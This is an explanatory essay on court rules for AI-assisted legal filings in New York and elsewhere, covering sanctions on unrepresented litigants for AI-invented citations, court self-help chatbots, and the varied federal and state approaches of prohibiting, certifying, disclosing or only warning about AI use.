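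Lawyers also have more chances than unrepresented litigants to learn about AI, because they take continuing education courses. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts wrote that a reminder that the existing rules apply to AI can be enough to guide lawyers, but that unrepresented litigants may not know those rules. That is hard to reconcile with the committee's expectation, in the same report, that these litigants will easily understand their duty to check a paper.

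Litigants without a paid legal database can still search for a case name and see whether a decision with that name, court and date appears. New York's court system publishes appellate decisions online for free, and free websites carry decisions from around the country. It is much harder to judge whether a decision supports an argument, or whether a later one overruled it. Soliman suggests that courts could offer unrepresented litigants a professional citation checker, but acknowledges that this would take significant resources and training.

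### The argument against restrictions

The committee thought it might be impossible to meaningfully restrict unrepresented litigants' use of AI. Even if a restriction worked, it could reduce access to the courts by discouraging people from using "a potentially powerful tool".

This argument is strongest for people who would otherwise have no help. A chatbot that explains a court notice imperfectly may still be better than nothing, though a lawyer would be better. Soliman describes a client of a San Francisco legal clinic who used AI to summarize hundreds of pages of documents, after which a lawyer could advise on the next steps, all in less than half an hour. AI sped up the lawyer's help in that example, which is not evidence that it can safely replace a lawyer.

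The committee recognized that people without legal training may find it "especially tempting" to use a program that writes a polished, seemingly authoritative brief in minutes. Such a brief can mislead the person who files it as well as the judge. Someone who believes an invented case guarantees victory might reject a good settlement or pursue a hopeless appeal.

The committee's bias subcommittee also raised concerns about unequal access to AI. Wealthier litigants and large firms can pay for better tools, while people without lawyers turn to general chatbots and are the most vulnerable to bad advice. A ban would not remove this inequality, because careful litigants without lawyers would lose a source of help while their opponents would still have lawyers.

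### A warning in Colorado and a dismissal in Missouri

*Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone, LLC* (Lipinsky, 2024) was the first Colorado appellate decision on an unrepresented litigant's invented citations. Alim Al-Hamim had sued his landlords over a carpet that smelled of cat urine, and a trial judge had dismissed the case. His appeal brief cited eight nonexistent cases alongside real ones. The landlords' lawyers did not report the fakes, but the appeals court could not find the cases and ordered Al-Hamim to provide copies or explain why it should not penalize him. He admitted that he had used AI and had not checked the brief.

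The court imposed no penalty because Al-Hamim had apologized, had no record of earlier fake citations, and had filed before any Colorado appellate court had ruled on the question. But it refused to let him file a corrected brief, and he lost the appeal. Lipinsky cited five similar cases in which judges had only warned or admonished unrepresented litigants. The cases came from federal courts in New York, Arizona and New Mexico and a state court in Wisconsin.

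Lipinsky was less sympathetic to the excuse of ignorance, because Al-Hamim filed his brief in June 2024, more than a year after news outlets across the country had reported on the fake cases in *Mata*. It is reasonable to argue that people could have known about the problem by then, though someone could easily have missed a news story about two lawyers in Manhattan.

The best-known case with a severe outcome is *Kruse v. Karlen*, which the Missouri Court of Appeals decided in 2024. Jonathan Karlen was appealing a judgment of more than $311,000 for an employee's unpaid wages, interest and legal fees, according to News From The States. Only two of the 24 cases cited in his brief were genuine, and neither supported his point. Karlen apologized and said he had hired an online "consultant" who claimed to be a California lawyer and charged less than one percent of what a lawyer would have cost.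 He said he had not known the consultant would use AI.

The Missouri Court of Appeals dismissed the appeal and ordered Karlen to pay $10,000 in damages for filing a frivolous appeal, partly to compensate the employee for her costs. Soliman mistakenly describes the payment as a fine for using AI to generate fake citations. Karlen had also filed an unsigned brief, omitted a required appendix after repeated chances to supply it, and failed to set out his grounds for appeal properly. The court considered the missing appendix alone enough to dismiss the appeal. *Kruse* is therefore poor evidence of the penalty someone without a lawyer would face for fake citations alone.

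### New York's gradual move toward penalties

New York's appellate courts were lenient at first. In *Dowlah v Professional Staff Congress* (2024), the Appellate Division, First Department, only cautioned a man who had cited several nonexistent cases. In *NewRez LLC v Morton* (2025), a homeowner facing foreclosure had cited four nonexistent cases. The same court wrote that such citations "should generally warrant sanctions" but imposed none. Two of the five judges in *NewRez*, Sallie Manzanet-Daniels and Margaret Chan, are also on the advisory committee, and Manzanet-Daniels sits on the subcommittee that helped draft Part 161.

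In *Augustin*, the car wash case, Justice Maslow ordered the father and son to certify their earlier papers under his AI rule by June 13, 2025. They missed the deadline, which led to the hearing that ended in a warning. The rule had called for a certification "by an attorney" and mentioned self-represented parties only in parentheses, so Maslow said he would amend it to make clear that it applied to them too. The defendants had also filed printouts of case law. One printout gave the nonexistent *Graziano* case a different holding from the one in their memorandum. A judge who asks for copies of cases should therefore require that they come from an official source.

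In February 2026, Bloomberg Law reported that New York judges were not imposing large fines on non-lawyers for fake citations. The Second Department imposed a small fine that May. According to FindLaw's *Julien v. Arthur*, the litigant, a father appealing a custody decision, had cited one nonexistent case as his only authority for claiming that the judge was biased. He had also left four bracketed instructions in the brief, including one to add details of the "alleged false facts".

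The father admitted relying on AI tools and apologized. The court fined him $250 and warned that the next penalty might be larger. It considered his conduct much less serious than the repeated fabrications in *LeTennier*, but wanted to deter other litigants. The court found the citation frivolous both because it lacked legal merit and because it falsely stated a material fact. The Second and Third Departments therefore agree more closely than the New York Appellate Digest's summary implied.

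| Unrepresented litigant's case | Invented cases | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kruse*, Missouri, February 2024 | 22 of 24 citations | Apology; blamed a consultant | Appeal dismissed, $10,000 in damages |
| *Dowlah*, New York, 2024 | Several | Admitted using AI software | Caution |
| *Al-Hamim*, Colorado, December 2024 | Eight | Admission and apology | Warning |
| *Augustin*, New York, 2025 | At least one, plus misused cases | Missed the deadline to certify | Warning |
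| *NewRez*, New York, October 2025 | Four | Not described in the decision | No sanction |
| *Julien*, New York, May 2026 | One | Admission and apology | $250 fine |

The father in *Julien* paid more for one invented case than the homeowner in *NewRez* paid for four, probably in part because different appellate departments decided the two cases. Judges may also be losing patience as the problem becomes better known. Courts elsewhere vary at least as much. Mealey's *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (May 2026) reports that one state appellate court dismissed an unrepresented litigant's action, another awarded thousands of dollars in legal fees, and a third issued only a warning. Mealey's *Arizona Court Hits Pro Se Appellant With Attorney Fees For AI Errors* (2026) reports that an Arizona court struck a brief with six inaccurate citations and made the man who filed it pay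 his sibling's legal fees.

Litigants can also use AI in ways that Part 161 may not cover. Soliman describes a New York appeal, *Dewald v. MassMutual Metro*, in which the First Department let an unrepresented litigant submit an argument on video. The speaker was an AI-generated avatar, which the litigant had not disclosed beforehand. A video is probably not a "paper", so the policy against mandatory disclosure would not discourage a court from asking about avatars in advance.

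### Should the penalties be the same?

Fairness to the other side is a good reason for equal penalties. An opponent who searches for a nonexistent case loses the same time whether a lawyer or a layperson cited it. People without lawyers are not always the weaker party. In both *Kruse* and *Augustin*, their opponents were workers claiming unpaid wages. The Missouri court also cited judicial impartiality as a reason to hold everyone to the same standards, and noted that unrepresented litigants had won appeals there using freely available case law.

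It is also somewhat condescending to assume that laypeople cannot check whether a case exists. A federal judge in Connecticut, whom the Second Department quoted in *Julien*, thought this excuse undermined "the capabilities of pro se litigants".

On the other hand, lawyers charge for their expertise, have better research tools than people who represent themselves, and accept professional duties in return for a license. A fine that a law firm could easily pay might cost a tenant a month's rent. Fear of such a fine could also keep people with good claims out of court, which would defeat the access-to-justice argument for letting them use AI.

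Dismissal is especially harsh for someone without a lawyer. When a lawyer invents a case, a judge can fine the lawyer and let the client continue, but an unrepresented litigant has no one else to take the blame. In *Julien*, the mother asked the court to dismiss the appeal, but the judges decided the custody dispute on its merits and drew no unfavorable inference from the father's use of AI. That was sensible, because the dispute also affected a child who had nothing to do with the brief.

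The better approach is to apply the same duty to everyone but adjust the penalty. Part 130 already allows this because it requires a reasonable inquiry and lets judges decide the amount of the penalty. A layperson can reasonably be expected to look up every cited case on a free website, but perhaps not to discover that a later decision has weakened one. The model rule is less flexible because its certification is unqualified.

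The father's $250 went to the state. The mother, who had exposed the fake case, received no costs, but she had not responded when the court invited submissions on sanctions or costs. Ordering the father to pay her the $250 instead would have been no harsher on him and would have compensated her for a little of the work he caused.

Soliman proposes that unrepresented litigants file a signed statement disclosing any use of AI, particularly for citations. Requiring this of everyone would go against Part 161's policy and add another form for people who already find court procedures difficult. Courts would avoid both problems by adding to existing forms an express confirmation that each cited case exists.

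### What help courts can offer

In December 2025, the committee was considering several ways to teach unrepresented litigants about AI. The courts could post videos on the court system's "Court Help" page and add plain-language guidance to the written information people receive at the start of a case, where it would reach them before they write anything.

The committee was also working toward its pilot project in Nassau County Family Court. People there must complete an information sheet with basic personal details before the court can assign their case. Many have no lawyer, some have limited English, and the court is short of staff. The subcommittee on access to the courts proposed using AI to help people fill in the sheet, after co-chair Angela Iannacci pointed out the opportunity. The committee wanted rigorous testing, human oversight and clear disclaimers before anyone relied on the tool.

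The subcommittee separately recommended a chatbot for the court system's website that would do one job, such as helping people find the right form for a small claim. The Alaska Court System has already introduced a chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant. It uses the same retrieval method as legal research services but searches only the Alaska courts' official self-help guides. If a parent asks how to respond to custody papers, it bases its answer on those guides and links to them.

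Court staff can check a set of guides in advance, but not the whole internet, and the parent can follow the links to confirm the answer. If the guides don't cover a question, the safest response is to say so and refer the person to court staff. An outdated guide would still produce an outdated answer. Officials in Miami told the subcommittee that preparing accurate content for their court's chatbot, SANDI, took significant work because the court's website was out of date. They also recommended that people rather than software translate the most popular pages.

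A court's chatbot must also avoid giving legal advice. The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that assists state courts, told the subcommittee that answers should be neutral and factual and should not recommend a "best" option. If a tenant asks whether to accept a landlord's settlement offer, the chatbot could explain what a settlement is and where to find a lawyer, but not whether to sign. That restriction protects the court's impartiality, but the tenant may then ask ChatGPT the same question.

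Some tools outside the state court system already offer more help. The nonprofit Housing Court Answers developed Roxanne with New York University's law school and the company Josef. It helps New York City tenants document repair problems and write to their landlords. Its developers estimated that adapting it to another area of law would take about three months, mostly to prepare and edit the legal content. The federal district court for northern New York has Pro Se Pal, a chatbot that can help people draft papers to defend a civil case there.

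The New York State Bar Association's *Report and Recommendations on Artificial Intelligence and Access to Justice in 2025* (2026) advises legal aid organizations to start with AI tools for their own staff and introduce tools for clients only after testing their safeguards. The association surveyed 206 people in New York's legal services sector, and 67 percent worried about inaccurate results. William Silverman, who chairs the court advisory committee's access subcommittee, helped write the report, so its advice is not fully independent of the committee's.

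The Legal Aid Society's HHIRT is a good example of giving AI tools to staff first. Paralegals on a housing helpline use it to find information that lawyers have vetted, so tenants can benefit from AI without having to judge its answers themselves. But a drawback of NYSBA's approach is that people who cannot get through to a helpline may use a general chatbot while they wait for something safer.

Most of this assistance concerns forms and procedures, while the litigants in *NewRez* and *Julien* got into trouble over legal arguments. An information sheet contains no case citations, so even a successful Nassau pilot would not stop litigants from citing invented cases. The access subcommittee was considering tools to help people write pleadings and motions, but had not decided whether the courts or legal aid organizations should provide them, or when such help would become the unauthorized practice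 of law. A free tool that only checked whether each cited case exists would avoid most of these difficulties, because looking up a citation is not advice on what to argue.

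## How other courts regulate AI in filings

Part 161 applies only in New York's state courts. A lawyer who files in a federal court in Manhattan, or in another state's courts, may have to disclose AI use, certify that someone checked the output, or avoid AI altogether. The subcommittee that helped draft Part 161 studied these rules nationwide, and the committee published the results as an appendix to its annual report.

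### Four kinds of rule

The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts sorted the rules into four categories but gave no totals. The table counts each of the appendix's 90 entries once, under the strictest category the committee marked for it.

| Category | What the rule does | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Bans AI in preparing filings, sometimes with exceptions | 6 |
| Certification | Requires a special statement that the filer verified the AI's output | 42 |
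| Disclosure | Requires filers to reveal AI use, without a special certification | 16 |
| Informational | Warns about AI or reminds filers to check its output | 19 |
| None of the four | Varies | 7 |

The committee coded all but one of the certification entries as also requiring disclosure. In total, 57 of the 90 entries allow AI but require filers to disclose its use. New York rejected this approach, the most common in the committee's collection.

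The collection leaves out judges without an AI rule, so it doesn't show what most judges do. The committee took the rules from a list that the RAILS (Responsible AI in Legal Services) project had last updated in June 2025. A statewide Illinois policy and an instruction for a single lawsuit each count as one entry. Five entries are nearly identical instructions from individual cases in one Virginia federal court, and another five come from Canada and New Zealand.

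The committee used Harvey AI, a legal AI product, to extract and analyze the rules, and warned that "mistakes are possible" because nobody had comprehensively reviewed the results. The classification is inconsistent. The committee marked an Illinois judge's reminder to follow existing rules as informational, but put an almost identical one from Pennsylvania in none of the four categories. Another entry appears to be a disclosure order that Magistrate Judge Fuentes had already withdrawn, according to Law360, so rules listed in the appendix may no longer be in force.

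### Where the committee placed its model rule

The committee put its own model rule "mainly within the Informational category" because the rule requires no disclosure and filers make its certification by signing the paper, without a separate statement.

This classification understates what the model rule requires. The committee defined a special certification as one that goes beyond any general certification a court already requires. Under the model rule, people who use AI certify that a paper contains nothing fabricated, without the reasonable-inquiry limit in Part 130. This is an additional certification, even though they don't have to write it out.

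The closest match in the appendix is an order from a federal judge in the Central District of California. Under that order, anyone who signs an AI-assisted brief certifies that they have checked the cited authorities. The committee put the order in none of the four categories, so it did not treat certification by signature consistently.

### An example of each kind

In a standing order, Judge Christopher Boyko of the Northern District of Ohio banned lawyers and unrepresented parties from using AI to prepare filings. Penalties range from striking the document to dismissing the lawsuit. Filers must also tell the court immediately if they discover that anyone used AI in a document in their case.

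Boyko's ban exempts information from legal search engines, such as Westlaw, and from Google and Bing. Since search engines now use AI to generate answers, a lawyer could copy AI-written text from a source the order allows. A similar ban from the federal court in Dayton, Ohio, also exempts Microsoft Word, which has a built-in text generator.

The Western District of North Carolina's ban requires filers to certify that they used no AI "in doing the research", apart from AI built into standard legal research services. Under the literal wording, a lawyer could research without AI, have a chatbot rewrite the argument, and still sign truthfully. Law360 described the certification more broadly, as a statement that AI was not used to help prepare the brief.

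Scott Palk, the chief federal trial judge in the Western District of Oklahoma, has a typical certification requirement. Under his *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*, filers who use generative AI must say so in the document and name "the specific AI tool". They must also certify that they checked the accuracy of every portion that AI drafted, including citations.

A standing order in the Northern District of Georgia, revised in October 2025, is stricter. Filers must certify their independent review under penalty of perjury, and time pressure is typically no excuse. New York's Part 130, by contrast, requires judges to consider how much time the filer had to investigate.

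The Northern District of Texas requires disclosure but no special certification of accuracy. A party who prepares a brief with generative AI must disclose this "on the first page" under a set heading, and the judge may ask which parts AI prepared. A party who files a brief without the disclosure "certifies that no part of the brief" was prepared with generative AI.

In Texas, a lawyer who files without a statement about AI certifies that they did not use it. This rule avoids the ambiguity of a missing statement under several New York judges' rules, and lawyers who do not use AI have nothing extra to write. A careless lawyer may still use AI and omit the statement, but a judge can then punish the false certification.

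The bankruptcy court for the Southern District of New York has an informational rule. Local rule 9011-1(d) warns that AI can produce inaccurate content and states that litigants "must review and verify any computer-generated content". Litigants do not have to disclose anything or add a statement to the document.

Of these four main examples, Palk's has the best evidence that it is still in force. The court's website displays it with his title of chief judge, which the committee's copy lacks. For Boyko's order and the Texas and bankruptcy rules, the latest evidence is the June 2025 list, so a lawyer should check each court's website before relying on them.

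### One brief in three New York courts

For example, a lawyer might represent a supplier whose customer has not paid. The lawyer uses a chatbot to draft three pages of the brief and a ranked Westlaw search to find the cases. The lawyer then reads every case, corrects the draft and checks each quotation.

If a New York state judge has no rule on AI, a lawyer signs the brief and files it. If the judge has adopted the model rule, the lawyer does the same, but the signature also certifies that the brief has been reviewed and contains no fabricated content.

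Vernon Broderick is a federal judge in the Southern District of New York, which includes Manhattan. His *Individual Rules & Practices in Civil Cases* (2025) require parties to disclose any use of generative AI in preparing a document. If AI helped with the drafting, they must also certify in the document that they independently verified the AI-drafted portions and complied with Rule 11. He may strike a document that does not comply, or impose sanctions.

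The Southern District of New York's *Certificate Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* is Broderick's model form. The lawyer ticks a box to show who reviewed the filing, then describes the steps taken to verify its authorities and factual assertions. The supplier's lawyer might write that she opened every case on Westlaw, compared each quotation with the original and checked for later decisions. One box is for filers who had nobody review the document, and it carries a warning that this violates the judge's rules.

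The form does not require lawyers to name the tool they used or identify the passages it wrote. This makes it less intrusive than Palk's rule or Justice Maslow's in Brooklyn. The answers are also more useful, because a judge learns more about a brief's reliability from how the lawyer checked it than from the name of a chatbot. A practical flaw is that the form has a blank for the filing's docket number, which suggests a separate document, while the rule requires the certification to be in the brief itself. The safest course is to put a short certification in the brief and also file the form.

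If the customer goes bankrupt and the lawyer makes the same argument in the Southern District's bankruptcy court, she does not have to include any of this. She must verify the chatbot's work and sign the filing under Rule 9011, the bankruptcy counterpart of Rule 11.

| | State court, no part rule | State court, model rule | Judge Broderick | Bankruptcy court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must she disclose the chatbot? | No | No | Yes | No |
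| Must she add a statement about checking? | No | No, her signature certifies it | Yes | No |
| What if she used only the ranked Westlaw search? | Nothing extra | Her signature probably still certifies the review | Exempt | She must verify any computer-generated content |

The last row shows that a lawyer who uses AI only to find cases on Westlaw may have to make a special certification under New York's model rule but not under Broderick's. Broderick exempts information gathered with AI "embedded in legal search engines", while Part 161's broad definition of AI probably covers a ranked search.

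Broderick's exemption covers only AI embedded in legal search engines, so a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to find cases should disclose it. If she then writes every word of the brief herself, she probably does not need the certification, which applies to drafting. Ropes & Gray describe the exemption more broadly, suggesting that parties may have to disclose AI used at any stage of preparation "except for research".

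Defendants can also move some lawsuits from state to federal court, a step called removal, and Broderick then requires them to file copies of the state pleadings. If the supplier's lawyer used AI to draft the complaint, she had no duty to disclose that in a state court without a part rule. But Broderick's AI rule covers "any documents filed with the Court", which literally includes the complaint once the defendant files a copy. He probably did not have such copies in mind, but a one-sentence disclosure would remove the doubt.

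### How Broderick and his colleagues apply their rules

Broderick decided *Perez v. Evans* about a month before his rule appeared. In that case, a man without a lawyer had acknowledged using ChatGPT 17 times in one filing, which still contained invented citations and quotations. Broderick imposed no sanctions, partly because the man had been open about using it. Disclosure alone had not made the citations reliable, which helps explain why a judge would also want to know how a filer checked them.

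That December, in *Bonsignore*, Broderick told the parties about his new rule. Because it had taken effect only recently, he ordered them to identify any documents they had prepared with generative AI. He warned that he would strike AI-assisted filings that lacked a signed certificate. This notice mattered because Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 83 generally bars penalties for breaking a judge's individual requirement unless the person had actual notice of it in that case.

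Other federal judges in and around New York City have different rules:

- Magistrate Judge Lee Dunst only cautions parties that their professional obligations still apply, according to Greenberg Traurig.
- Magistrate Judge Arlene Lindsay, who sits in the same district as Dunst, requires disclosure of "AI" but certification only for text drafted by "generative AI".
- Judge John Cronan told litigants who had cited nonexistent cases to certify, in any later AI-assisted filing, that they had personally reviewed the authorities and how. In a different case, he warned a man who had filed frivolous AI-written motions that any more would lead to a ban on using AI in his filings.
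- Three judges of the Court of International Trade, a federal court in Manhattan, require filers to identify AI-drafted text and certify that using the program did not expose confidential business information.

These rules can change at short notice. The Southern District of New York's *Recently Amended Practices* page lists six judges who changed their practice rules between November 20 and December 4, 2026. Broderick was not among them, and the page doesn't show whether the changes concerned AI. The district now lists AI guidance among its rules.

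A lawyer who regularly works in both systems could keep a short record for each brief, noting the AI tools used, the passages they drafted and how someone checked them. She could then complete any of these judges' forms in minutes. The record would not help before a judge who bans AI, so she should read the judge's rules before drafting.

### Statewide rules in Illinois, New Jersey and Florida

Illinois has a policy much like New York's. Its Supreme Court allows lawyers and litigants to use AI if they comply with legal and ethical standards, and says that disclosure "should not be required in a pleading". Part 161 also uses the words "should not", so Illinois's experience is useful for predicting how New York judges might treat it.

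The statewide policy had not produced uniform practice even within the section of Cook County's court that handles mortgage foreclosures. The committee's appendix contains three orders from that section. Two required filers to include a statement in any document that AI had helped create, and even to disclose using AI to analyze an opponent's document. The third borrowed much of the state policy's wording and told filers they need not disclose AI use. The two judges who required disclosure may have written their orders before the policy and not revised them. They may also have read "pleading" narrowly, to mean complaints and answers but not briefs.

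The Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* is closer to the state policy. It requires no disclosure for ordinary filings but prohibits AI-generated citations that are fabricated "or otherwise not verified". A lawyer who files an AI-generated citation without checking it breaks the rule even if the citation is correct. The duty is to check, so a careful lawyer can be sure of meeting it. New York's model rule requires both a careful review and an assurance about the result.

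New Jersey's Supreme Court has relied on guidelines that apply lawyers' existing ethical duties to AI. Florida began similarly, by adding warnings about generative AI to the commentary on its ethics rules, but in 2026 it went further and required lawyers to certify their citations. This requirement does not fit neatly into the committee's four categories, which sort rules by what they require of people who use AI.

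### The stalled federal rulemaking

The federal courts have no equivalent of Part 161, and a national rule on AI-assisted briefs does not appear close. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November 2026 that officials were "inching toward mothballing" a prominent AI project. The obstacles included the burden on litigators, the slow pace of policymaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

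Judging by the timing and Law360's description, that project is most likely proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules developed the proposal, and the judiciary released it for public comment in August 2025. The rule would apply to evidence rather than briefs. If a party offered a program's output, such as an estimate of a car's speed before a crash, without an expert witness, the judge would have to apply the reliability tests for expert testimony.

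If the judiciary abandons Rule 707, lawyers who use AI to write briefs will still have to follow Rule 11 and whatever their court or judge requires.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered an AI rule for its own filings but decided against it in 2024. Law360 reported that several law scholars hoped the decision would deter other courts from adopting such rules. Federal district courts in Texas still differ. The Northern District requires filers to disclose AI use, while the Southern District issued a general order in May 2025 that only warns them to check AI's work.

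### Uniform rules or local experiments

The committee's main complaints about the rules set by individual federal judges were that lawyers struggle to keep track of them, that many are vague or too broad, and that they may discourage the use of helpful tools.

Judges in the Northern District of Illinois, which includes Chicago, have different rules on AI. The committee's appendix contains one order from that court that bans AI drafting, others that require disclosure, and one that only reminds filers of existing rules. Courts commonly assign cases to judges at random, so whether a lawyer may use a chatbot can depend on chance, and the lawyer may not know which rule applies until after filing the complaint.

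The complaint about vagueness also has support. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) found that many orders conflate AI with generative AI. But statewide rules can be unclear too, and a flaw in one affects every courtroom in the state. Part 161's definition leaves some doubt about whether it covers ordinary search and grammar tools. The claim that varied rules discourage lawyers from using helpful tools is plausible, especially for those who work in many courts, but the committee offered no measurements to support it.

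Some local rules contain good ideas that the committee did not discuss. The federal court in Hawaii requires a declaration from anyone who relies on an "unverified source", which can be an AI program or a generic brief bought online. The filer must confirm that the material is not fictitious. Filers do not need a declaration if all the sources are on Westlaw, Lexis or a similar service.

Hawaii's approach avoids much of the committee's objection to disclosure. A lawyer who confirms that every source is on Westlaw does not have to mention AI, and the rule also covers unreliable text written by people. The rule's weakness is that a lawyer who has not looked up the sources will not know that a declaration is necessary. It also did not prevent further local rules. Judge Leslie Kobayashi of the same court separately requires everyone who uses generative AI to disclose and certify it.

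The Court of International Trade's concern with business secrets is another good reason for AI rules to vary between courts. Its judges handle confidential commercial information, so they have a reason to ask about AI that doesn't apply to most lawsuits. A single national rule might leave out protection for this information or impose it on courts that don't need it.

Individual judges can also correct mistakes quickly. Fuentes dropped his disclosure order once he found it unnecessary, while New York took five months to get from the committee's memorandum to a final rule. But varied rules are useful as experiments only if someone compares the results. Fuentes based his decision on his own experience, and other judges learned little from it about whether disclosure reduces errors.

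New York could run such a comparison while keeping its statewide policy. Broderick requires filers who use AI to describe how they checked their citations. A few of the state's judges could require the same of every filer, without asking about AI. Court staff could then see whether those judges received fewer invented citations than other judges did.
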